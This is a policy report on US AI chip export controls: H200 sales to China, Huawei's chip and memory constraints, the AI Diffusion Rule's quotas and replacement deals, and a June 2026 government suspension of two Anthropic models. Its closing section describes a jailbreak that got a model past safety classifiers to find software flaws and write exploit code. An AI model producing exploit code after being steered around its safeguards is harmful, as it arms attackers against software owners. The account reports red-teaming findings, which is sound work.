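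In December 2025 Trump offered a much better chip, the H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and more memory. The Commerce Department began considering licences case by case in January 2026. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but they have to pass through the United States on their way to China so that the US government can collect a 25% tariff. By May Washington had approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the official in charge of export controls, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

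Few Nvidia H200 chips arrived, and Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, still described deliveries as negligible in July. The two governments had set conflicting conditions. According to Tom's Hardware, American regulators required Chinese buyers to use their H200s inside China, while Beijing told companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad. ByteDance and Tencent received their first chips in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that each was thought to have an American allowance of up to 100,000, but that China required most of these to stay outside the mainland.

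By early November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval, according to two unnamed people in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed H200-generation chips to China and had no plans to resume, but she did not say why. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) puts these sales at $2.4 billion for the quarter to 25 October, which would pay for 80,000 to 96,000 chips at $25,000 to $30,000 each. Either buyers paid for most of the Hong Kong stock in other quarters, Nvidia has not yet counted it as sold, or the 600,000 figure is too high.

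Chinese companies still wanted the chips, but their own government was enforcing much of the cut-off. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card, the RTX Pro 5500, which needs no licence.

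### Huawei's output against Nvidia's

Huawei designs the Ascend line, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips. The research group Epoch AI compared the two companies' output and current products. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same amount of arithmetic.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, 2025 | 0.8 million | 4.5 million |
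| AI chips, 2026 (estimate) | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Compute of the 2026 chips, in H100-equivalents | 0.88 million | 23 million |
| Peak speed of a current chip, four-bit operations | 2 petaflops (Ascend 950) | 13.5 petaflops (B300) |
| Memory bandwidth of a current chip | 4 terabytes a second (Ascend 950DT) | 8 terabytes a second (B300) |

Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each does roughly a seventh as much arithmetic, so its total compute is under 4% of Nvidia's. Huawei's Ascend 950 does about half the arithmetic of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei partly makes up for its weaker chips by connecting many more of them into one machine. Its current system links 384 chips where Nvidia's links 72, and the next will link up to 8,192. Data will have to share congested routes in a machine that large, and Huawei has not published the figures needed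 to judge how well it works.

*China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960DT, should be ready in the first quarter of 2027, nine months ahead of schedule. Even so, Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in speed per chip to grow to about 17.5 times by 2027, because Nvidia's next generation improves more than Huawei's.

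### Manufacturing and yield

SMIC makes most of the processors for the Ascend 950. Without extreme ultraviolet light, it has to print the finest layers in several passes with older machines, which takes longer and creates more chances for errors. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia's newest chips use. Epoch AI expects this twofold gap to last until at least 2030.

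The share of chips on a wafer that work is called the yield. SMIC does not publish its yield, though press reports in early 2025 put it at about 40% for Huawei's AI processors, up from 20% a year earlier. A simple formula shows why the size of the chip matters so much:

yield = e^(−D × A)

Here D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the chip. In an example from Epoch AI, a 137-square-millimetre phone chip has a yield of 70%, which implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At that rate, the yield would be about 18% for a chip of 665 square millimetres, the size of each of the two processors in Huawei's Ascend 910C, and about 35% for one of 400 square millimetres, the size in the Ascend 950. A wafer would then produce roughly three times as many working processors of the smaller size, which is probably why Huawei accepted a smaller chip.

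Even so, SMIC could probably make enough processors. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, conservatively estimates SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, and expects Huawei to need at most 20,000 to make millions of Ascend processors.

### High-bandwidth memory

Memory is harder to find. Epoch AI estimated where the memory for Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 comes from.

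| Chips | Memory |
|---|---|
| 750,000 | Slower, cheaper memory that Chinese companies can make |
| 430,000 | Samsung HBM from a stockpile, and HBM that smugglers brought in during 2025 |
| 240,000 | HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC |
| 80,000 | Newly smuggled HBM |

A third of the chips depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which the controls were supposed to block. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of it in late 2024, before the ban took effect. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, but warns that its smuggling figures are speculative. Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, also contained processors made by TSMC. Huawei had bought roughly $500 million worth of TSMC wafers through another Chinese company, Sophgo, which has denied any dealings with Huawei.

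SemiAnalysis expects CXMT's HBM capacity to grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. But if Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its total compute would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Huawei recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, blaming a shortage of components, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

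### Public money and the Chinese market

China invests public money in chips mainly through a national semiconductor fund known as the Big Fund. The state, its banks and other public companies put in about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, or roughly $100 billion in all. Local governments spent a good deal more, some of it badly. A chip factory project in Wuhan with a planned investment of 128 billion yuan failed in 2020 without making a chip. The Big Fund invests across the whole chip industry, so nobody can say how much of its money went to AI chips.

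Chinese AI chips have gained customers. Nvidia held 66% of the Chinese AI chip market in 2024, according to Bernstein estimates cited by Tom's Hardware. In 2025 its share fell below 60%, while Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million AI chips, according to IDC figures in Tom's Hardware. In *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026), TrendForce expects Chinese suppliers to take nearly 90% of the high-end market in 2026, up from the roughly half it had forecast eight months earlier. In May, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had "largely conceded" the Chinese market to Huawei, Forkast reports.

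These shares depend on what analysts count. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* estimates that Chinese companies will ship 2.12 million high-end AI chips in 2026, more than double the 2025 figure. The three internet companies ordered more RTX Pro 5500 cards than that, but the cards are too weak to count as high-end. The shares also leave out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, about a third of all the compute in the country, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The shares also exclude Nvidia chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, which American rules generally allow, according to Epoch AI.

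Market share is also easier to win when the government keeps competitors out. In late 2025 Reuters reported that Beijing had banned foreign AI chips from data centres that receive state money. This gives Chinese chipmakers a much larger captive market than CII ever had.

### What Chinese models run on

Huawei's chips are much closer to Nvidia's for inference than for training. Cunningham (2026) estimates in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that an Nvidia GB300 does the inference work of about three Ascend 950DTs but the training work of eight to ten. In training, thousands of chips must continually exchange updates, and Huawei's software wastes more of the chips' time. For inference, the 950DT uses about as much energy per word of output as Nvidia's chip.

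Chinese developers divide their work accordingly. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model, released as a preview in April 2026, for Ascend chips and partly trained it on them. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that the company had about 16,000 Ascend chips, which he considered equal to 4,000 recent Nvidia chips. That would be enough to serve DeepSeek's customers. The company also plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times. That is about half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

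DeepSeek and other leading Chinese laboratories still largely use Nvidia chips for their most demanding training runs. DeepSeek earlier tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia.

Since then another company, Meituan, best known for food delivery, has completed a very large training run without Nvidia. It trained its LongCat 2.0 model in 2026 on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion of them for each token (a word or part of one). By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token, so training on 35 trillion tokens took 6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion, or about 10²⁵, operations. Cunningham thinks the chips were probably Huawei's older Ascend 910B or something similar, and that the final run took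 around 33 days.

LongCat performs about as well as Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model. Cunningham estimates that training a stronger Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, would take 50,000 Ascend 950DTs about 49 days. The same number of Nvidia GB300s could in theory do it in five. China can therefore train large models on its own chips, but each attempt takes much longer, so developers can run fewer experiments.

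### Did the controls backfire?

Huang argued in May 2025 that the controls had failed. He said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50%, and that Chinese companies had gained the motivation and government support to catch up. Huang had a commercial interest, but Huawei's leaders have made a similar claim. Forrester reports that Eric Xu, one of Huawei's chairmen, said in 2025 that the controls had forced the company to build its own supply chain.

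The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues instead that the controls on machines have held back SMIC's technology so much that Huawei can neither match Nvidia's chips nor make enough of its own to compensate.

The disagreement is partly about what the controls might have accelerated, which could be China's effort (money, orders and engineers) or its results (how soon it has chips as good as Nvidia's, or as much compute as it would have had without the controls). There is good evidence that they increased the effort, although China had started well before the controls.

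Huawei set up its chip design company, HiSilicon, in 2004, and a 2006 government science plan included large programmes for advanced chips and the machines that make them. The Big Fund followed in 2014. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan published in 2015, set a target of meeting 70% of the country's needs for core components at home by 2025. The results were poor. IC Insights, a market research firm, estimated that factories in China supplied about 17% of the chips the country used in 2021, and foreign companies owned most of those factories.

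Chinese buyers could get better chips abroad, so they had little reason to help local suppliers improve. In April 2018 the United States banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, for seven years. ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks, and Trump lifted the ban in July. If anything triggered China's effort to make its own chips, it was probably this ban and the controls on Huawei in May 2019. The second and third rounds of the Big Fund were each larger than the one before. Naura, a leading Chinese maker of chip machinery, roughly tripled its sales between 2021 and 2024.

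Huawei's history shows most clearly the difference between effort and result. It launched the Ascend 910 in August 2019, when TSMC still made its chips. On paper the 910 was about twice as fast as Nvidia's V100, then the standard chip for training, though Nvidia's next generation overtook it within a year. Few Chinese laboratories bought the 910, mainly because their software ran on Nvidia. Seven years later Huawei has far more customers, but its current chip is about a seventh as fast as Nvidia's.

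Huawei's phone chips also fell behind. In October 2020 it introduced a chip made by TSMC with a 5-nanometre process, among the most advanced at the time. Its next comparable chip, made by SMIC, came in August 2023 and used an older 7-nanometre process. Losing access to TSMC set Huawei back three years and a generation of manufacturing, despite its intense efforts to recover. Part of the gap in AI chips comes from Nvidia's unusually fast progress, which the controls did not cause. But Huawei could have used the same TSMC processes as Nvidia if the United States had let it.

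Two Chinese memory makers, Fujian Jinhua and CXMT, provide a second comparison. In October 2018 the Commerce Department restricted exports to Jinhua, a state-backed company close to producing memory chips. American engineers left its factory within days, and its plans stalled for years. CXMT, which had begun at about the same time, could still buy American machines. It became China's largest memory maker, worth roughly 500 billion yuan after its first day of trading in 2026, according to Cunningham. It now makes high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for Huawei. Access to machines doesn't fully explain the difference, because Jinhua had also lost its Taiwanese partner and faced criminal charges in the United States.

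The argument that the controls backfired is much stronger for finished chips. Denying Chinese laboratories the best Nvidia chips gave Huawei the customers it had lacked in 2019. Those customers find faults in Huawei's software, which it can then fix. But the effect was weak as long as Nvidia could sell slightly worse chips in China. In 2024 analysts expected Nvidia to sell about a million H20s there, around twice as many chips as they expected from Huawei. Demand for Huawei's Ascend chips became secure only when Beijing restricted Nvidia's sales too. Chinese companies' orders for H200s in 2026 suggest that many would have gone back to Nvidia if their government had let them. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training, when they can get them, for at least the next few years.

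If the United States had denied China only finished chips, China would probably have a stronger chip industry today, because Huawei would have had the customers who could no longer buy US chips and could still have had TSMC make its chips. So far, denying China manufacturing, memory and chipmaking machines has mattered more than denying it finished chips. About 10% of the AI compute installed worldwide since 2022 is in China, including chips China makes itself, compared with 72% in the United States.

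The controls on machines also have gaps. China's imports of chipmaking machines directly from the United States fell by about a third in 2025, to $2 billion, but imports from Singapore and Malaysia reached $9.1 billion. The figures in KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* imply that those two countries' sales rose by more than $2.5 billion, while direct American sales fell by about $1 billion. Companies such as Applied Materials have factories in Singapore, so much of this trade may be legal. SMIC and CXMT still rely partly on foreign machines to grow, so their growth is weak evidence of how well China could do without them.

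Russia lost the same suppliers but built much less. After it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States extended the foreign direct product rule to the whole country. TSMC stopped making Russia's Baikal and Elbrus processors, and no Russian factory could make them. Russia had no manufacturer like SMIC and no domestic market large enough to pay for one, and it has since relied mostly on chips that middlemen bring in through other countries. Western Europe has not faced such a cut-off. It has no maker of AI chips on Huawei's scale, and its companies keep buying from Nvidia.

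The controls may still help China in the longer run. Huawei plans to stack two layers of circuits in its AI chips from 2030, which would fit more transistors into the same area without extreme ultraviolet light. The export controls don't cover most of the machines that join the layers. But Nvidia expects to stack its own, denser circuits in 2028. Epoch AI estimates that even if China increased its HBM output about eighteenfold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, Huawei would make chips equivalent to 12 million to 18 million H100s in 2030. That is less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

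## Chip quotas by country: the AI Diffusion Rule and what replaced it

Despite export controls on China, Nvidia could sell its best chips to most other countries without a licence, and Chinese companies could buy through foreign subsidiaries or rent computers abroad. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, announced a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, set up tiered access, which gives different countries, companies or users different rights to the same chips or models. BIS wanted to stop chips from reaching China and to keep the largest clusters, which can train frontier models, in countries it trusted.

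### Who got what

The rule divided the world into three groups. The middle group included about 120 countries, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025).

| Group | Members | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Allies | Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan | No quota, but buyers had to certify that they would not pass chips on |
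| Middle group | Most other countries, including Poland, Switzerland, India, Israel, Singapore, Brazil and the Gulf states | A quota for each country, with several ways to exceed it |
| Countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and others | BIS would normally refuse a licence, as before |

The quota was 790 million points of total processing performance, the score that also decided which chips needed a licence for China. An H100 scores about 15,800, so each country could have imported about 50,000 of them under ordinary licences between 2025 and the end of 2027. Nvidia's newer B300 scores about 54,000, so about 14,600 of them would have filled the quota. *The Parting Blow*, a note on the rule by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, points out that every country in the middle group had the same quota. India, with 1.4 billion people, had the same quota as Malta,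 with about half a million.

### A data centre in the middle group

Suppose a middle-group country wanted a data centre with 100,000 H100s, which would draw roughly 150 megawatts. After 15 May 2025, when exporters had to start complying with the rule, the country could have imported chips in five ways.

| Route | H100s allowed | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a licence | 1,700 a year for each buyer | Each calendar year |
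| Ordinary licences | 50,000 for the whole country | Total to the end of 2027 |
| Ordinary licences after the government gave security assurances | Up to 100,000 for the whole country | Total to the end of 2027 |
| A local company with trusted status | 60,000, rising to 100,000 and then 320,000 | Mid-2025, the end of 2025, and 2027 |
| An American or allied company with trusted status | Up to 7% of its worldwide computing power | After approval |

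Ordinary licences would have covered half the data centre's chips, and only if no other licensed buyer in the country wanted any. Security assurances from the government could have doubled the quota, but the data centre would have used all of it.

Winning trusted status, which BIS called "validated end user", would have been quicker for the local operator. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a trusted company's chips did not count against the national quota. Each such company had its own allowance, so a second one could have built another data centre of the same size. BIS sized the allowances to stay about a year behind the clusters it expected the best models to need.

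A foreign cloud company could also have built the data centre, but the 7% limit meant that it would have needed at least 1.4 million H100s worldwide. Only the largest American companies were close to that number in early 2025. Trusted companies from the United States and the allied countries could put no more than a quarter of their computing power outside those countries, and American ones had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

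The quota was therefore less strict than it looked. BIS wrote that it wanted the limits to encourage companies to qualify for trusted status, which required accepting a long list of conditions.

### The price of trusted status

CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* reprints the conditions for trusted status. A trusted company had to meet the strictest security standard that the US government applies to its own cloud suppliers, vet everyone with unescorted access to the building, keep its server rooms windowless, and report twice a year where its chips were. A company from the middle group also needed an arrangement between its government and Washington. Either government could cancel it, and the company might then lose its trusted status.

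Trusted companies also had to show that they no longer depended on advanced chips or network equipment from Chinese companies. In Clayton and colleagues' model, a supplier gains power when its buyers give up their alternatives, and this condition required buyers to give up Chinese alternatives in advance. They could still use chips from anywhere outside the embargoed countries, including chips they developed themselves, but China was the only country besides the United States whose companies designed AI chips in large numbers.

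The rule would also have limited how the finished data centre could be used. At 40% of their peak sixteen-bit speed, 100,000 H100s can perform 10²⁶ operations in about a month, enough to train a frontier model of early 2025. BIS treated models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations as among the most advanced, and a trusted company needed its permission to train one in a middle-group country.

### Control over models

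The rule also required a licence to export the trained parameters, or weights, of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. BIS regarded weights as riskier than chips because a thief can copy them and send them anywhere instantly. Companies from the United States and the 18 allies could store such weights in most countries if they met security conditions. BIS would normally refuse a licence for other companies outside those countries.

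The control also covered models made by non-Americans, under the foreign direct product rule, which the United States had already applied to Huawei's chips. A Brazilian company that trained a large closed model on Nvidia processors would have needed American permission to export the model's weights.

BIS exempted open-weight models because it judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being. No open-weight model was known to have passed the threshold. BIS also exempted closed models that were no better than the best open one, since there would be no reason to steal a model when an equally good one was free to download. The bar for control would therefore have risen as open models improved. The rule put no new limits on using a closed model through its maker's servers, the kind of access that became an issue when two Anthropic models were suspended in June 2026.

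### Objections from allies and American companies

Only ten of the EU's 27 members were among the 18 allies. A German company could have bought as many chips as it liked for a site in Germany, but would have faced limits for a site in Poland. On the day BIS announced the rule, European commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said the EU should be able to buy American chips without limits, and that its purchases were an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Polish ministers complained that the United States had left out one of its closest military allies.

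American companies objected at least as strongly. Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided" and warned that it would push buyers towards other technologies. In February 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued that countries in the middle group would turn to China, as many had done for 5G telephone networks. Both companies stood to lose sales, and their objections fit Frieden's expectation that groups that profit from a network will lobby their government to keep it open.

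Defenders of the quotas replied that China had few chips to sell. Huawei could fill foreign orders for 5G equipment in the 2010s because it could have its chips made at TSMC, which it can no longer do. Jeffrey Kessler, an official in the administration that had dropped the rule, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all would go to Chinese companies. Epoch AI later estimated four times as many for 2025, but Chinese demand absorbed those chips too.

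China could have supplied only a small share of the chips the quotas allowed. Epoch AI expects the chips Huawei makes in 2026 to match the computing power of 880,000 H100s. If China had exported all of them, they would have matched the full quotas of about 18 of the 120 countries. Smith's warning is harder to dismiss over a longer period, because a buyer that adopts Huawei's software for a small system today may buy much more when Huawei has more to sell.

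### From quotas to deals

On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, BIS announced that it was dropping the rule. It told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS argued that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. On the same day, it warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American export rules.

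That week President Trump visited the Gulf. Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, said it would buy several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the United States announced plans for a huge group of data centres in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement that would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with about a fifth going to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies building there. If these were B300s, one year's shipments would have been 34 times the UAE's three-year quota under the old rule.

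Approvals came more slowly than the announcements. In November 2025 the Commerce Department gave two Gulf companies, G42 and Humain, initial authorisation to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each. Under the abandoned rule's scoring system, that comes to about 1.9 billion points per company, more than twice the old national quota. It is also almost exactly what the rule would have allowed each of them in early 2026 if they had qualified as trusted local companies.

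The terms were similar too. G42 had agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024, and the UAE promised large investments in the United States. By August 2026 the export regulations included a list, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740*, of approved UAE buyers who could receive certain advanced chips without a licence. The main difference was that the old rule had published terms for every country, while a deal depended on what a government could offer and whether Washington wanted it. Few countries in the middle group could offer as much as the UAE.

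In July 2025 Trump also ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme for exporting complete AI systems. Groups of American companies would offer packages of chips, servers, models, security and applications, and the government would support selected packages with loans and diplomacy. One stated aim was to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries. The programme makes the American offer more valuable to buyers, whereas the quotas had restricted it. It would also make switching suppliers harder, because a buyer that gets every part from one group has more to replace, as European cloud customers have found.

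### The rules of 2026

After the quotas ended, BIS focused on China again. Its January 2026 rule on H200-class chips limited shipments of each product to China to half the volume sold in the United States (BIS, 2026). The rule kept the presumption of denial for licences to Chinese-owned companies in other countries, so a Chinese company had a better chance of getting a licence for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Malaysia.

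Abandoning the quotas also made it unclear whether an older licence requirement still applied. Since November 2023 exporters had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains that the AI Diffusion Rule had moved part of this requirement to a new place in the regulations, so it might have lapsed when BIS stopped enforcing the rule. In May 2026 BIS announced that the requirement still applied. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) advises exporters that a buyer's address in Singapore, the UAE or Malaysia does not show whether a sale needs a licence.

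Renting remained legal, so a Chinese company could use chips it could not buy if they were in a foreign data centre. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reports on Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company suspected of selling such access.

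In November 2026 BIS narrowed this gap with a new rule. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang, by then Nvidia's former chief executive. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million points of computing power, equal to about 760 H100s. The limit applies worldwide, and the computing power of data centres that share work over a network is added together.

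The rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights. It also brought back licence requirements for some of the middle group. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand as additions to the countries that needed licences before 2025, because of the risk that chips there might go on to China. Poland and Portugal do not need licences. American-owned data centres in the five countries are also exempt, though exporters must report the shipments. A Malaysian company must therefore wait for a licence to buy Nvidia chips, while an American competitor in Malaysia can buy them at once. Malaysian customers may find it easiest to rent the best chips from an American company.

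Malaysia went from a published quota to no quota and then to individual licences in 22 months. A government planning a data centre may find that uncertainty harder to deal with than a quota.

### Malaysia's Huawei announcement

On 19 May 2025, six days after BIS dropped the quotas, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced a national AI system that would run on 3,000 Huawei Ascend chips by 2026. The Malaysian company Skyvast was to build it. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, cited the announcement as proof that Chinese systems were already competing abroad. Within about a day, the minister's office withdrew the remarks, and the trade ministry described the plan as a private project without government backing. Huawei said it had not sold any Ascend chips in Malaysia.

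The affair gives some support to both sides. A country in the middle group did consider Chinese chips, as Microsoft and Nvidia had predicted. But even if all 3,000 had been Huawei's best chip of the time, they would have matched only about 2,300 H100s, less than 5% of the quota Malaysia had just been freed from. The quick withdrawal resembles that of the Turkish banks that dropped Russia's Mir cards after a warning from the US Treasury. Malaysia's data centre industry depends on American chips and customers, and BIS had just warned about Ascend chips. In July 2025 Malaysia moved further towards the American position by requiring permits to re-export American AI chips.

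Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Huawei had also offered a few thousand older Ascend chips to buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, but hadn't completed a sale. It was offering remote access to better chips that stayed in China, which suggests it didn't want to part with them. Huawei is short of memory, so it has little reason to send many chips abroad now.

The rule did not last long enough to show whether quotas drive buyers to China. No shipment was refused under it, and buyers had only four months to react. A new president took office a week after the announcement, so a sensible buyer would have waited to see whether the rule survived. The Malaysian plan does not settle the question either, since it became public after the quotas were gone and nobody has shown whether the quotas prompted it.

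### National data centres

Several governments in the middle group were already funding their own computing power. In March 2024, ten months before the rule, India approved a programme worth about 104 billion rupees ($1.2 billion) to give its researchers and start-ups cheap access to AI chips. By late 2025 the programme had about 38,000 processors, most of them from Nvidia and other American companies. In July 2024 Brazil announced a four-year AI plan worth 23 billion reais (about $4 billion), which included a supercomputer. The quotas cannot have caused either programme, and both would have needed American chips to succeed.

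Malaysia is also trying to design chips. It set out a national chip strategy in 2024, and in March 2025 it agreed to pay the British company Arm $250 million over ten years for access to its designs. Companies that start from Arm's designs would still need a foreign factory to make an advanced processor.

The largest public plan is the EU's "gigafactories", very large data centres for training and running AI models. The Commission announced four in February 2025, each with about 100,000 advanced chips, and raised the number to as many as five that April. Xinhua reported that by November 2026 the plan had grown to seven, at a cost of about €30 billion. Public money is to pay for about a third of the construction, and private investors the rest. Poland and the Baltic states proposed a joint site, which the quotas might have prevented. If it had 100,000 B300s, it would score 5.4 billion points,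 seven times Poland's old quota and slightly more than even a trusted Polish company could have held in 2027.

Europe has no maker of comparable chips, so the gigafactories will almost certainly run on American-designed chips, mostly Nvidia's, that TSMC makes in Taiwan. At the original size, seven sites would need 700,000 chips, or about 12% of Nvidia's expected output for 2026. The EU's public supercomputers already depend on Nvidia and its American rival AMD.

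If European companies own and run the sites, they will remove one kind of dependence. An American court could not order a European operator to hand over a customer's files as easily as it could order Microsoft, and American sanctions on a customer would not automatically close its account. An operator with American investors or a large American business would still have to worry about both, as Total did over Iran.

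Europe would still depend on American chips, though a cut-off would do its harm more slowly. Gigafactories could keep running the processors they had, but these would age while competitors replaced theirs. If two-thirds of the €30 billion goes on chips and servers that last five years, Europe will have to spend about €4 billion a year to replace them, mostly on American products. American law also applies to the chips in Europe. Under the November 2026 rule, a gigafactory that planned to rent a Chinese carmaker more than 760 H100s' worth of computing power would need an American licence before its Nvidia chips could be delivered.

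The EU does fund the design of European processors. DARE, a project to develop chips for supercomputers and AI, began in 2025 with a budget of €240 million for its first three years, less than 1% of the planned cost of the gigafactories.

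## Frontier models: the June 2026 suspension and the responses to it

The gigafactories will let European companies run AI models on computers in Europe, but nobody will sell them copies of the leading American models to run there. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, keep the parameters of their best models secret. In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using two new Anthropic models, and the company switched both models off for everyone. The order lasted 18 days.

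### Access by invitation

Anthropic was already restricting access to its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview. In early April it made the model available to about 50 organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing. The model was unusually good at finding security flaws, which companies could use to repair their own software but criminals could use to break into it, so Anthropic did not put it on general sale. By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

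On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Glasswing, including operators of power, water and health services. The countries include India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, according to the Free Press Journal. The AI Diffusion Rule had sorted buyers by country, but Glasswing admitted individual organisations, so a company could have the model while its government did not. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the new organisations.

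A week later the company released one new model in two versions. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards. Smaller AI systems called classifiers checked each request and sent any that looked like hacking to an older model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected Glasswing partners.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
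| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreigners from both, and Anthropic switches them off |
| 26 June | Some American organisations get Mythos 5 back; OpenAI limits its new model, GPT-5.6 |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department withdraws the order |
| 1 July | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 return |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |
| 10 September | The European Commission confirms that the EU's cybersecurity agency has Mythos 5 |

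### The letter of 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. in Washington on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. The letter, which Bloomberg (2026) quotes, required the company to get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for Americans too. Its older models kept working.

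The letter cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, Freifeld reported for Reuters. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) summarises a fuller account from David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI. According to Sacks, a partner trusted by both sides had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic refused the administration's request to fix the fault or withdraw the model. He said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable, and presented the order as a last resort.

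The partner was Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and rents it computers. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the jailbreak as asking the model to read a particular set of code and fix any flaws. The company said the government had offered only verbal evidence, and that recalling models over faults this small would stop every leading developer from releasing new ones. Anthropic later tested eight other models on the most serious example, and all eight produced the same demonstration, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

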